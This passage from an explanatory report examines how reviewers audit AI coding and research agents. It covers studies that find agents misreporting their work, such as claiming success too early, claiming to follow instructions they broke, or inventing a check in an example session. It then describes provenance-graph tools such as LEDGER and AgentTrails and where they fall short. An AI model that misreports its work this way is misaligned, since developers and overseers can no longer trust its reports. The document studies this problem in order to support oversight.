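The researchers chose the 99 claims to cover each type of verdict the model gave, rather than purely at random, and took them only from claims that the matching rules couldn't place. So neither 66 nor 36 out of 99 is an estimate of how many claims are supported in general. The claims were also hard for the human to judge. In an earlier round that included a third option, "partial", 77% of the judgements were "partial". Much of the difficulty is in deciding how much support is enough, and a yes-or-no answer hides that.

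The failed check matters less for the omission result. A lenient model counts too many actions as reported, so it can only make omission look lower than it is, and not by much. Even if the model approved every claim in a four-claim report, the report would still omit at least 93% of 59 actions. But because so few claims can cover only a small share of the actions, omission would be high whatever the claims were, which makes it a poor guide to what a report contains.

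Haiku 4.5 is an old, small model, and newer ones do better. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and traces from their own SWE-chat sample and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 59.71% of those that human annotators had marked. They then told the same model to extract each claim, compare it with the trace and look for the kinds of error they had catalogued. With these instructions, it found 86.98%, and 90.93% of its flags were correct.

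That still leaves about one unfaithful claim in eight undetected. Some false alarms occurred because the guided model was too strict. In one session, the agent said that a package installer had created a file. The file hadn't existed before, and the installer had run successfully and normally creates it, but the model flagged the claim because the agent hadn't checked afterwards that the file was there. A reviewer could use such a system to decide which claims to check first, but can't assume that the claims it passes are sound.

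### Reports that developers objected to

Developers' reactions can also reveal inaccurate reports. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, a tool that exports coding conversations. They used GPT-5.4 to find moments when a developer corrected an agent or pushed back, and a second pass to discard those that the conversation didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes. Two experts reviewed 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

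In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported the status of its work, usually by announcing success too early. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. An episode could involve more than one problem. In over a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an instruction that it claimed to have followed.

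One developer asked an agent to recheck a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place and the feature was complete. The developer then tried to add an extra IP address and got an error, because the database had no column for it. The agent's list of parts may have been accurate, but the developer had also asked whether the feature worked.

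From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell, but misreporting grew as a share of them. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and confident completion more than honest reporting. The growth could also come partly from a shift towards command-line sessions, most of which came late in the period. Misreporting is more common in these sessions than in code editors (26.66% of episodes against 20.36%). When the researchers analysed the two settings separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

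The 22.58% is a share of visible problems, not of sessions or reports. A developer who believes a false report doesn't object to it, so the method misses those reports. Yang and colleagues avoided this by checking reports whether or not anyone had complained, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of their sample. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, found severe overselling in only 1.8% of sessions from the same collection, SWE-chat. Its model judge treats "tests pass" as unsupported if the trace has no test run, but calls a case severe only if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, so small overstatements count towards the 37% but not the 1.8%.

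Even a minor misreport takes time to sort out. In the cases Yang and colleagues followed, the user sent a median of three further messages, and the agent spent a median of about five and a half minutes responding and running tools.

A reviewer with little time can start with the claims of success. *AgentSWE* checked the final reports of agents that built or improved other agents. The nine reports it found unsupported all claimed that the work was complete. In 21 other reports, the agent said it had failed or had finished only part of the task, and the record contradicted none of these reports.

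## LEDGER: a graph from the final claim to its evidence

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommended linking each outcome claim to the action that verified it. LEDGER (Layered Evidence and Decision Graphs for Execution Review), a research system from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, draws such links across a whole session. Kim, Miao and Liu published it in August 2026. A reviewer can start from the agent's final claim, follow links back to the files, commands and tests behind it, and open the original record of each one. A language model draws the links, so some may be wrong.

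### Recording the session

LEDGER records a session through lifecycle hooks, which are small scripts that the agent's software runs at set moments, such as the start of a session or the end of a tool call. It also copies the transcript, the file in which the software saves the session, and treats this copy as the authoritative record.

Hooks alone would leave gaps. OpenAI's *Hooks*, the documentation for this feature of the coding agent Codex, explains that a hook can receive a tool's name, input and output after each call, even if the command failed. But in May 2026 Codex hooks caught only the simpler shell commands and missed web searches. A copied transcript should fill many of these gaps, but OpenAI warns that the transcript's format may change, so an update to Codex could break a program that reads it.

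These gaps matter because a reviewer may treat the absence of a tool call as evidence against a claim, as with the ledger check in the invented shop session. If the agent had checked an online ledger with a tool that the hooks missed, a graph built only from hooks would make a true claim look fabricated.

A program with fixed rules then turns the captured material into Trace Records. This step involves no judgement, and the same input always gives the same records.

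### Three layers and six kinds of link

The Trace Records form the bottom layer of the graph, and a language model builds the two layers above it. The model first groups the records into Evidence Nodes, which are events a reviewer might want to inspect, such as a command and its output. It then groups the work into Workflow Nodes, which are phases of the session, and labels each with one of six categories. The phases in the two published examples include inspecting files, planning, writing code, repairing it and checking the output. Artefacts such as plots and changed files also appear in the graph, as fixed points that the nodes connect to.

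The model adds six types of link. Their names mostly explain themselves, and in the shop session they would look roughly like this:

| Link | What it connects | Example from the shop session |
|---|---|---|
| frames | A request or plan, and the work it shapes | The manager's question, and the decision to compute totals |
| uses | An action, and its input | Step 4, and clean.csv |
| produces | An action, and what it makes | Step 4, and totals.csv |
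| informs | A finding, and a later step it affects | The duplicate rows, and the patch to clean.py |
| checked_by | A change or artefact, and a check on it | None, because no step checked the patch |
| supports | Evidence, and a claim | totals.csv, and the refund total, if the model overlooks that the file is out of date |

LEDGER captures only the bottom layer. The model decides which records belong together, which phase they represent and which type of link connects them, so all six types of link are inferred. Software could record the "uses" and "produces" links directly, but a "supports" link always involves a judgement.

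The six types also include no link for evidence that counts against something. Two of the nine relations that Wang and colleagues list do this. One marks contents that conflict, and the other marks a record that still exists but that nobody should rely on any more. In the shop session, totals.csv became a record of the second kind once the duplicates were discovered. LEDGER could show that this discovery informed the patch but not that it undermined the totals, so the path from the refund total back through totals.csv to the sales file would look complete.

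### From the overview to the records

A reviewer would probably begin with the dashboard's view of the Workflow Nodes, which outlines the session. Selecting a phase shows its events, and selecting an event shows the tool call, its result, its links and any related artefacts. From there the reviewer can move to the Trace Records, or to a file and the phase that produced or checked it.

The same display works for both claim-first and artefact-first review. A reviewer can start at the final claim and follow its "supports" links, or select a plot or a code change and look at the steps around it.

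The dashboard also lets a reviewer check the graph. The records under each node stay visible, so a reviewer can compare an event's label with the command the agent ran. LEDGER produces coverage summaries too, which come from fixed processing, as the Trace Records do. These summaries are worth checking before relying on a gap in the graph, because if the graph has no link to a test, the agent may not have run one or the model may have left it out.

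### The air-quality analysis

Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two tasks. In one, they asked an agent to clean a table of hourly air-quality measurements and describe how the main pollutants vary over a typical day. The agent had to report the number of rows, the date range and the missing values in each column, then compute the mean for each hour of the day and find each pollutant's peak hour. It also had to produce a short report, a table of missing values, a table of hourly means and a plot.

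The file appears to be the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Air Quality* (2016), which contains 9,358 hourly readings from a polluted roadside in an Italian city. Its publishers marked missing values with −200, which software will average like any other number. Suppose that 19 of 20 nitrogen dioxide readings for eight in the morning are 110 and the other is missing. The correct mean is 110, but a script that leaves the −200 in will get 94.5. That is still a plausible level of pollution, and the error could move the peak to another hour. The mistake is easier to miss because the repository's table of variables lists the pollutant columns as having no missing values.

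From the final claim about the daily pattern, a reviewer can follow the graph backwards:

1. The claim links to the report, the tables and the plot.
2. These artefacts link to a phase in which the agent previewed and checked its output, and to the successful run of the script that produced them.
3. That run came after a repair, in which the agent had patched the script.
4. The repair links to a failed run. The script had tried to format a table with a function that needed an optional piece of software, which wasn't installed.
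5. Before writing the script, the agent had planned the cleaning and the summary.
6. Before the plan, it had previewed the file, counted the rows, looked at the last rows and checked which software was available.

Someone who opened only the finished files would see no sign of the failed run. The failure probably did no harm, since it concerned the format of a table rather than the data. The reviewer can confirm this by reading the patches, which should change how the script writes its table and leave the calculations alone. The reviewer can also check that all the delivered files came from the successful run, because a script that crashes partway through can leave files behind, and one of these could go out of date as the shop's totals did.

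The order of steps 5 and 6 also shows that the agent inspected the file before deciding how to clean it. Its choices could therefore reflect the actual format, though the record of the inspection doesn't prove that they did. To find out whether the agent handled −200 correctly, the reviewer has to open the script or look at the table of missing values, which the dashboard places next to the results. If that table contained only zeros, the script almost certainly treated −200 as a measurement. The reviewer can also compare the reported number of rows with the repository's 9,358, a check that doesn't depend on anything the agent wrote.

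### The NetworkX change

In the other task, the agent had to add a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function finds the shortest route between two points that passes through a list of other points in a given order.

To get from A to D by way of B and then C, the function can join the shortest routes from A to B, B to C and C to D. Because the order is fixed, the result is the shortest possible route. If the function could choose the order, it would have to consider many more routes, since even five stops can come in 120 orders. The request also allowed a route to pass through the same point twice. Otherwise, a stop at the end of a dead-end branch would make the task impossible.

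The agent had to use the library's existing shortest-path functions, avoid listing B and C twice where the legs join, and follow the library's conventions when a point or a route doesn't exist. A reviewer who knows NetworkX well could judge most of this from the finished code, but one who doesn't would want to know what the agent looked at before writing the function.

Tracing back from the patch, the reviewer sees that the agent searched for where NetworkX makes its shortest-path functions available, read the general shortest-path module and the tests for nearby code, and checked the lists of functions in the documentation. It then put the new function in the general module. The graph connects the patch to the existing functions it reuses and to the requirement that the route visit its stops in order. The reviewer can check whether the agent had a reason for placing the code there.

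Tracing the work forward, the reviewer finds two stages that the final diff merges into one function. The agent first wrote the function and tested it, and the tests passed. It checked how the existing functions respond when a point isn't in the network only after that. It then added a guard in the code to catch this case, added a regression test meant to fail if the problem returns, and ran a second, narrower set of tests.

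The agent's closing message mentioned only one passing test run. The trace shows that the two runs covered different things:

| Behaviour | Where the agent tested it | State of the code |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the stops in order when all connections count equally | First run | Before the guard |
| Visits the stops in order when connections have different lengths | First run | Before the guard |
| Handles a point that isn't in the network | Regression test, added for the second run | With the guard |
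| Handles two stops with no route between them | Neither run, as Kim and colleagues describe them | |

This table gives a reviewer two things to follow up. One is whether the second run repeated the earlier tests. If it didn't, the agent never tested the ordering on the final code. A small guard is unlikely to have broken it, but under the rule in *Knowing When to Stop*, a check from before the last edit doesn't support a claim that the finished code works. The other is the missing route, which the user specifically mentioned. The existing functions may well handle it correctly, since the new function calls them for each leg, and one extra test would show whether they do.

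The final claim has "supports" links to the changed files, the documentation update, the test run, a check that Python could import the function, and the agent's last look at the diff. These links have the same label but provide different amounts of support. A changed file shows that the agent made an edit. The import check shows that Python can load the function, and only the tests show that it gives the right answer in some cases. A reviewer who just counted the five links would greatly overestimate the evidence. In the database case Yang and colleagues described, the edit was also real, but the tables it should have created never existed.

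### How far to trust a "supports" link

The two examples show that a reviewer can follow LEDGER's links to relevant records in sessions of this kind. Kim and colleagues did not measure how often the links are correct or test whether the graph helps people review sessions faster or find more mistakes. They chose both tasks themselves and don't report that either final claim was wrong, so the examples don't show whether the graph would expose a false claim or make it look true.

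A wrong "supports" link could do more damage than a missing one. A reviewer who sees no evidence for a claim has a reason to look further, but a link to a real test or file suggests that a person or a tool has already compared the evidence with the claim.

A test on different material gives some idea of how often models make this mistake. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, which is unrelated to LEDGER despite the name, Chen, Yu and Wang (2026) gave an AI agent 2,335 claims from three fact-checking collections, each with a packet of evidence. The agent had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, contradicted it, did some of each or was insufficient. Its answers matched the collections' labels for 67.6% of the claims. The best simple method the researchers tried, calling every claim supported, matched 38.5%.

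The agent labelled 770 claims as supported, and 165 (21%) of them were wrongly labelled. Most of the 165 came from a collection about climate change, where claims are often broad and a reader has to combine several sentences to judge them. The agent was worst at recognising mixed evidence, which it identified in only 44 of 192 cases. This matters for agent sessions because a closing message such as "added, documented and tested" can easily be partly wrong.

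The 21% isn't an estimate of LEDGER's error rate. Chen and colleagues used published claims and supplied the evidence, while LEDGER's model also has to find the evidence in the session. But a test result may be easier to interpret than a paragraph about the climate. Links labeled "supports" still need checking, as did the verdicts of the lenient model judge in the study by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich.

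LEDGER could also produce a different graph from the same session on a second run. Kim and colleagues call for repeated runs to measure this. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a small test of this kind, on written reasoning instead of agent sessions. Its pipeline extracted claims from the same text three times. For each pair of runs, the overlap was the number of shared claims divided by the number of distinct claims across both. It averaged 0.89 for Kimi-K2 Thinking and 0.79 for DeepSeek V3.2. With 25 claims in each set, an overlap of 0.79 means that about 22 appear in both and three in each set are missing from the other. This is fairly stable, but the missing claims could include an important one, such as the claim about the ledger. The test also didn't compare links, which leave more room for variation.

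Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the graph can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. They therefore treat it as an aid to an audit and keep the source records visible, so that a reviewer can check any link that matters. This is reasonable for links that a reviewer opens, but it helps less when the model has left out a claim or an event, because there is then nothing in the graph to open. It also depends on reviewers looking at the records, which the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues seldom did. Displaying evidence doesn't necessarily change that habit. When 26 researchers used *PaperTrail* (2026), which links an AI system's answers to passages in papers, they trusted the answers less but still relied on them.

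### Recording more and inferring less

Kim and colleagues want LEDGER to infer less. Better instrumentation could record file reads, file changes, command outputs and test runs directly. For data analysis, it could also record which earlier column each table column came from, so that the model wouldn't have to infer this from a script and a preview of its output. (Applying fixed rules to an existing log, as AgentTrails does, also reduces the model's part.) They also want the display to show how each link came about, distinguish recorded links from inferred ones, and highlight unsupported claims and artefacts that nobody checked.

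A system can record more by watching the computer as well as the agent. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a system that separates what the agent's software reported, such as a command, from what the operating system did, such as start a process or change a file. Connecting the two is hard because several processes may be running at once. ExecWeave can link a command to a process if exactly one observed process fits, and it labels the link as inferred. If two processes fit, it draws no link. Wong and Chen reason that blaming the wrong agent for an effect can be worse than admitting that the cause is unknown.

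Despite this caution, ExecWeave's portable version can link to the wrong process. It checks the running processes only at intervals, so it can miss one that starts and ends quickly. If the missed process was the right one and a single wrong candidate remains, the system will link to that candidate. In tests on three workloads, the median increase in running time from recording ranged from 62% to 409%, so a ten-minute job would take between about 16 and 51 minutes. Wong and Chen did not measure whether the result helps people find faults.

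Labelling the links takes less work. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) gives each link one of three grades: observed if the trace shows the access, declared if added logging supplies it, and inferred if it rests on an assumption. *Soei* (2026) describes a system that records a confidence score for every inferred link, along with the version of the method that produced the link and the identifiers of the events behind it, so a reviewer who doubts the link can see where it came from.

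A graph's overall appearance can't replace such labels, because a graph with the wrong connections can look much like a correct one. For six collections of agent runs, Zhao rewired the graphs so that each step depended on the same number of earlier steps as before, but on different ones. A program then tried to predict from the graphs which runs had failed. After Zhao corrected for the number of comparisons, the program did not do clearly better with the real graphs than with the rewired ones in any collection. The program used only four summary measures, two of which the rewiring couldn't change, so correct links may still help a person who follows them one at a time.

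Better recording could make LEDGER's "uses" and "produces" links much more reliable, although Zhao notes that even an observed link shows only that two steps touched the same resource. Recording would help less with "supports" links.

### Graph of Trace: the agent reports its own steps

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph of Trace*, built a similar display for agents that do scientific research. They presented it in July 2026 as a system demonstration at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Kim and colleagues say their own system, LEDGER, differs mainly in that it captures the session from outside, while Graph of Trace relies on the working agent to report its steps.

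In Graph of Trace, the working agent calls a reporting tool whenever it finishes a subtask, giving a title, a description and a list of the earlier results the subtask depended on. A second model, the Monitor Agent, turns the report into one or more nodes and chooses their parents, the earlier nodes they follow from. A program then checks the format and rejects links that form loops or point to nodes that don't exist. It adds valid nodes to a record that can only grow, so later steps can't rewrite earlier ones. The researcher sees the conversation on the left, the growing graph in the middle and the details of a selected node on the right.

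The graph is easy to read partly because it leaves a lot out. The instructions tell the working agent to report actions it has carried out and to omit planning, debugging and raw logs. In the air-quality analysis, an agent following them would probably have reported a finished script and a set of results, but not the failed run or the repair. LEDGER's graph contains more, but a reviewer can see from it that the first attempt failed.

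Self-reporting is also a problem when the report is false. The program that checks the format can confirm that a node has a valid parent, but not that the agent did the work. If the shop's agent reported its invented ledger check as a finished subtask, the check could enter the graph like any other node. However, the instructions require an analysis step to come with a file that someone can inspect, so a missing file might reveal that the check never happened.

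Gao and colleagues tested their system more than Kim and colleagues tested LEDGER. Five experts in AI, neuroscience and biology used Gao's system in seven cases where an agent reproduced or explored published research. They judged 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 links to be correct. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the graph's usability at 4.29 on average, compared with 2.51 for working from the raw conversation, logs and code.

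These figures are encouraging, but the test was very small. The experts rated how easy the graph was to use, and nobody measured whether they found more errors with it. The ratings for raw logs also include a 0.8, which is below the scale's minimum. The case with the most nodes, 23, had the lowest usability rating, a 2, although another with 21 nodes got a 4. Real sessions can be much longer, and Gao and colleagues say their display still lacks good ways to collapse a graph with hundreds of nodes.

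The share of correct links is also a poor measure of how many links are missing, and Gao and colleagues did observe missing links. In one case, an agent compared several machine-learning methods, but the graph did not connect all of the experiments to the final report. A reviewer working back from the report could have missed an experiment that contributed to the conclusion. In other cases, the Monitor Agent attached a new line of work to the end of the previous one, which made independent experiments look like consecutive steps. Sometimes the working agent finished several subtasks before reporting any, though it usually caught up at the next report. Gao and colleagues list "Reliance on Agent Compliance" as a limitation, because the graph will have gaps if the agent skips its reports.

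*BrainPilot* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, adds a check. Its team of agents carries out brain research and still logs its own output to a Graph of Trace. Before the user receives a report, a separate Auditor agent compares the report's numbers, file references and citations with the evidence in the session's folder, and marks each as confirmed, unverified or disputed. Such an Auditor should notice that the shop's folder contains no ledger, but it could still confirm the refund total, because the number in the report matches the one in totals.csv.

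## AgentTrails: working out from a log which action used which output

LEDGER's hooks have to be in place before a session starts, but often all that remains of a session is an ordinary log. AgentTrails takes such a log and works out afterwards which tool call used the output of which earlier one, mostly by matching text. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, describe the prototype in a July paper for a workshop at VLDB, a database conference. (This group, at New York University, is not the one that surveyed users of coding agents.)

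The graph's nodes are either actions (tool calls) or artefacts (the calls' inputs, outputs, files and returned values). Every link joins an action to an artefact, so a reviewer can go from a file to the call that used it, then to what that call produced, and so on. The graph has no "supports" links to claims, so it is better suited to artefact-first review. A reviewer who starts from a claim must first find the artefact it came from.

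### The matching rule

Linking a call to its own output is easy, because the log stores each response with the call. It is harder to find out what a call used. AgentTrails searches each response for keys, which are strings that identify an output, such as a filename, a web address or a storage ID. It then links an output to a later call if the call's arguments contain one of the keys:

link output e of call j to call i if K(e) ∩ refs(arguments of i) ≠ ∅ and j < i

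Here K(e) is the set of keys for the output, and refs is the set of things the arguments refer to. The condition j < i means a call can only use something that already exists. It also keeps the graph free of loops, so if an agent runs the same test five times, the graph shows five actions.

The rule can link calls that are far apart in the log, and it doesn't link neighbouring calls that share nothing. It works best when every key is unique. For example, if a tool gives each saved table a new ID, a later call that contains the ID almost certainly refers to that table.

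The rule also depends on what the response contains. If a script saves a file without printing the file's name, AgentTrails has no key for that file and can't match it to a later call that names it.

### Three grades of link

The links that this rule produces are exact matches, which AgentTrails treats as its most reliable grade.

Semantic candidates come below them. These are based on weaker signs of a connection, such as a number, search term or column name that appears in an earlier response and again in later arguments. AgentTrails stores them only as possible links, and they can easily be coincidences. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) gives the example of an agent that passes the same text to three analysis tools. Simple value matching would chain the three calls together, although each one got the text from the user's request.

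The third grade consists of edits that a language model proposes. The model receives the draft graph and the candidates, and suggests changes. AgentTrails accepts a change only if it passes three checks, which the invented shop session can illustrate:

- The change must refer to nodes that exist. A link from a ledger to the step that computed the totals should fail, because the graph contains no ledger.
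- It must respect time order. The corrected clean.csv from step 6 can't be an input to step 4.
- It must join an action to an artefact. A direct link from clean.csv to totals.csv would fail, because the step that made one from the other has to come between them.

These checks catch impossible links, but a wrong link can pass all three. AgentTrails keeps the three grades separate, so a reviewer can at least see which links came from the model.

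*SearchAtlas* (2026) gives some idea of how accurate a model can be at a related task. It compares 50 of its graphs of web-search sessions, which a model helped to build, with graphs that people had checked. On average, about one link in seven in the model-assisted graphs was wrong, and about one true link in nine was missing.

### An eighth step in the shop session

Suppose that the shop's manager now asks how many refunds there were, and the agent adds a step:

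8\. It runs count.py on clean.csv to count the refunds.

By this time the agent has made clean.csv twice. Version 1, from step 3, contains duplicate rows, and version 2, from step 6, doesn't. Suppose also that clean.py prints the name of the file it saves. The string "clean.csv" is then a key for both versions, and both existed before step 8. Applied literally, the rule links step 8 to both of them:

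| Command in the log | Links to clean.csv by the rule | File the script actually read |
|---|---|---|
| Step 4: `python totals.py clean.csv` | Version 1 | Version 1 |
| Step 8: `python count.py clean.csv` | Versions 1 and 2 | Version 2 |
| Step 8, with the filename written inside the script: `python count.py` | None | Version 2 |

The rule gets step 4 right only because version 2 did not exist yet. It links step 8 to both the file with duplicates and the file without them, so a reviewer can't tell from these links whether the count includes duplicates.

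In the last row, the command doesn't name the file, so the count appears to have no source. The original session has the same gap if the commands in steps 3 and 6 name only the script, clean.py. The script opens sales.csv, but the rule can't connect the cleaned data to that file. If the log contains the script's text, a model may propose the missing link. This is harder if the script takes the filename from a settings file or builds it from the date.

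*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026), which describes a way to repair an agent's work after it has relied on a false memory, notes that missing links leave some damage undiscovered, while false links cause good work to be thrown out. In the shop, a reviewer who knows that version 1 is faulty would follow the false link and might reject a correct count. If the count had come from version 1 and the link was missing, the reviewer would have no reason to suspect the count.

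### Choosing the most recent version

One remedy is to link each call only to the most recent match, which correctly gives version 2 in step 8. Zhao uses a similar rule for files and web pages in *GRADE*, connecting each access to the latest earlier access to the same resource. For one collection of database tasks, though, Zhao connects each important write to every earlier read, because the trace doesn't show which read the agent relied on.

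El Yadouni and Li tested several such rules on artificial travel-planning dialogues. Each dialogue came with a plan written as code, so they knew the true source of every value. The dialogues contained 15,775 true links, and on average about eight earlier calls could have supplied a given value. In the table, precision is the share of a rule's links that were correct, and recall is the share of the true links it found.

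| Where the rule draws a link | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| To every possible source | 36.5% | 100% |
| To one source at random | 40.3% | 44.0% |
| To the most recent possible source | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| Only if there is a single possible source | 100% | 7.1% |

When each action was linked to every matching output, as the published AgentTrails rule does, nearly two-thirds of the links were wrong. AgentTrails would probably do better on logs with unique IDs, where few outputs share a key. Linking only unambiguous matches avoided mistakes but missed almost all the correct links.

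The rule of choosing the most recent source may not work as well on real logs. The researchers had replaced each variable with a unique token, so a token in a call's arguments was almost perfect evidence that the call depended on something earlier, and the rule only had to find the source. Real agents reuse filenames and mention files they never open. El Yadouni and Li also point out that the same generator produced the dialogues and the plans, which makes their patterns more regular than an agent's.

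The most recent source can also be the wrong one. In a separate test, a language model following fuller instructions got 248 of 250 links right. In both mistakes, the model credited a stored value to a sorting step, but the agent had stored the unsorted version. The same thing could happen in the shop if the agent restored version 1 of clean.csv from a backup before step 8, using a command that printed nothing, because step 6 would still be the file's latest recorded producer.

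### What hashes and file events would settle

A content hash would identify the version. It is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and in practice files with different contents never get the same one. If the software had stored a hash whenever the agent wrote or read clean.csv, the hash at step 8 would match version 2, or version 1 if the agent had restored the backup.

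Each version of a file has to be hashed while it still exists. *VIVID* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that identifies each version by its path and content hash, so notes on an earlier version stay attached to that version after the agent overwrites the file. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that fingerprints every file an action touches, so it can mark the files cited in its notebook as current, stale or unverified.

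A simple version number is less reliable. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) reports a coding session in which the software raised a file's version number whenever the agent read it, although the hashes show that the contents had not changed. One of these reads led the software to mark five earlier tool outputs as out of date.

Hashes can't reveal every problem either. At the end of the shop session, totals.csv has the same hash as in step 4, because only clean.csv, the file it was made from, has changed. To detect that the totals are out of date, the software also needs the link from totals.csv back to version 1 of clean.csv.

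When a script opens a file that its command doesn't name, file-system events would supply the missing link. The operating system handles every request to open a file, so a monitor at that level can record that count.py opened clean.csv. Comparing the folder before and after each command is simpler, but it shows only what the command wrote, not what it read.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a monitor for Linux. It follows the agent's process and every process it starts, without changes to the agent's code. On three coding tasks, it increased running time by 0.4% to 4.9%, averaging 2.9%. ExecWeave, the recorder that Wong and Chen tested, added at least 62%. The methods and workloads differed, so a team would have to measure the slowdown on its own machines.

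Like any captured link, a file event doesn't prove that the file's contents affected the result. Programs also open many files that a reviewer doesn't care about, such as software libraries, so the display has to filter them out. And if a script gets its data from a remote database, there may be no file to record.

With both kinds of record, a reviewer could tell which output step 8 used. The file event would show that count.py read clean.csv, and the hash would show which version.

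### A physics calculation

Wu and colleagues demonstrate AgentTrails on a task from SciAgentGym, a collection of scientific problems for agents with tools. The agent had to find the hyperfine transition frequency of an imaginary hydrogen atom whose electron has a spin of 3/2 instead of the real 1/2. In hydrogen, the electron and the proton behave like tiny magnets, and the atom's energy depends slightly on how they line up. The transition frequency corresponds to the gap between two of the resulting energy levels.

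In the log, the calculation is a series of tool calls with numbers in their responses. The graph shows how they fit together:

1. The agent obtained physical constants, the magnetic factors of the electron and the proton, and the value of the electron's wavefunction at the nucleus.
2. It combined these into a single number, the hyperfine constant A.
3. It used A twice, to calculate the energy shifts of the two levels, which physicists label F = 1 and F = 2.
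4. It calculated the transition frequency from the two shifts, and made some plots.

Wu and colleagues compared the graph with the benchmark's list of expected tools and found that the agent had covered the required steps. A reviewer can also check that both shifts used the same value of A. If the agent had corrected A after calculating only one shift, the frequency would mix old and new values but could still look reasonable.

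However, the structure doesn't show that the physics is right. If the agent had entered the wrong magnetic factor for the proton, the graph would have the same shape. A reviewer who knows the standard formula can check part of the answer separately. The shift of each level is A/2 × F(F + 1), minus an amount that is the same for both levels. The gap is therefore A/2 × (6 − 2), or 2A, which the reviewer can compare with the agent's answer.

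Links between numbers are harder to recover than links between files. A number has no filename, so AgentTrails probably has to match the value itself. An agent may round the number before reusing it, and a common value such as 2 will match many unrelated calls.

### Comparing several runs

An agent can take different steps each time it gets the same request, and a reviewer may want to know why one run went better than another. AgentTrails starts with an overview that shows how often each run used each tool, along with details such as the run's score and cost. The user can select runs from this overview and merge their graphs.

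To merge graphs from different runs, AgentTrails describes each tool call by its tool name, the structure of its inputs and outputs, its neighbours in the graph and the original data it traces back to. It scores how similar two calls are on each feature, from 0 to 1, and takes a weighted average. It then combines similar calls from different runs into one node. If two runs both have a link from a filtering step to a joining step, the merged graph shows one thicker link and records which runs it came from.

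Wu and colleagues demonstrate this on runs of Discovera, an agent for biological research, that all attempted the same gene-set task. The run with the highest score had used fewer tool calls than several others. Its graph showed a direct path:

1. The agent loaded two cancer datasets.
2. It kept the results that passed a statistical cut-off (a false discovery rate below 0.05).
3. It selected the columns it needed and joined the tables.
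4. It removed genes that differed across the board.
5. It tested whether known groups of related genes appeared among the rest more often than chance would explain.

The researchers merged this graph with those of the next two runs. The lower-scoring runs had extra branches and detours, which Wu and colleagues suggest removing or preventing with better instructions.

That could be a mistake if the unusual step is useful. Suppose three agents analyse the shop's sales and only one looks for duplicates. In the merged graph, its check would be a side branch that the other two agents skipped. A reviewer should open an unusual branch before treating it as waste, especially if the score measures only the final answer.

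The merging can also go wrong. If the weights emphasize tool names too much, two Python commands that do different jobs may end up as one node. Wu and colleagues say the similarity measure and its weights still need tuning and testing.

### PROV-AGENT: recording links during the run

A developer who controls the agent's tools can record the links as they occur. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Oak Ridge and Argonne National Laboratories that does this. The system extends W3C's PROV model with terms for AI agents, including their prompts, responses and model calls.

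The developer adds a decorator, which is a line placed above a function, to record that function's inputs and outputs each time it runs. The developer also adds a wrapper around the language model to record each prompt and response, along with the model's name and settings. When a tool relies on the model's answer, the system links the tool call to that answer.

Souza and colleagues show how this would work for a metal 3D printer. Sensors measure each layer as the printer makes it, and a physics model predicts the effects of different settings for the next layers. An analysis program scores the options, and an agent picks one. The agent's choice for one layer also feeds into its choice for the next, so a mistake can spread through the part.

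If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, an engineer can retrieve the scores the agent had, the prompt it sent and the answer it received. The engineer can also trace the choice back to the sensor readings, or forward to everything that depended on it. The forward search may return too much, because each choice is an input to the next. In a part with 1,000 layers, a fault in layer 2 is connected to all 998 later choices, whether or not it affected them.

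Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. They demonstrate five types of query on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They don't measure how much work the code changes take, how much they slow the system down or how many links they miss.

The main drawback is that someone has to prepare every relevant tool in advance. This is manageable for the printer, where there are a few tools with well-defined inputs and outputs. But a coding agent often has one general tool that can run any command. A decorator on that tool would record the text `python count.py` and whatever the script printed, but not that the script opened clean.csv. Recording during the run would then leave the same gap as AgentTrails, unless the developer also recorded file-system events.

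Once a session has ended, reviewers can only work out the links from the log. It makes sense for a team that uses an agent every day to record file reads and hashes, because this takes little work compared with investigating an ambiguous link later. Decorators are more worthwhile where a wrong decision is expensive, as with a metal part that takes thousands of layers to print. Some links will still have to be inferred. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) describes a research workbench that records whether the agent declared the link between a file and its producer or the software inferred it.

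### How much testing the links have had

Wu and colleagues marked the 234 correct links in 10 traces by hand. They call the preliminary results promising but give no precision or recall, and say a full evaluation is under way. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) name AgentTrails as one of the systems closest to their own but add no measurements of it.

Even with full results, 234 links would give only a rough estimate. If AgentTrails found 90% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about four percentage points either way, assuming the links were independent. Links in the same trace share tools and file formats, so they aren't independent, and the true margin would be wider.

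There is also no standard test to use instead. Wang and colleagues list 25 entries for benchmarks and datasets in their survey, and find that none tests the complete provenance chain. That chain runs from evidence and tool outputs, through the agent's memory and intermediate claims, to its final answer, its effects on other systems and any repairs. They give 16 entries full marks for making traces of what an agent did available, and four for labelling which evidence supports a claim, but no entry gets full marks for both.

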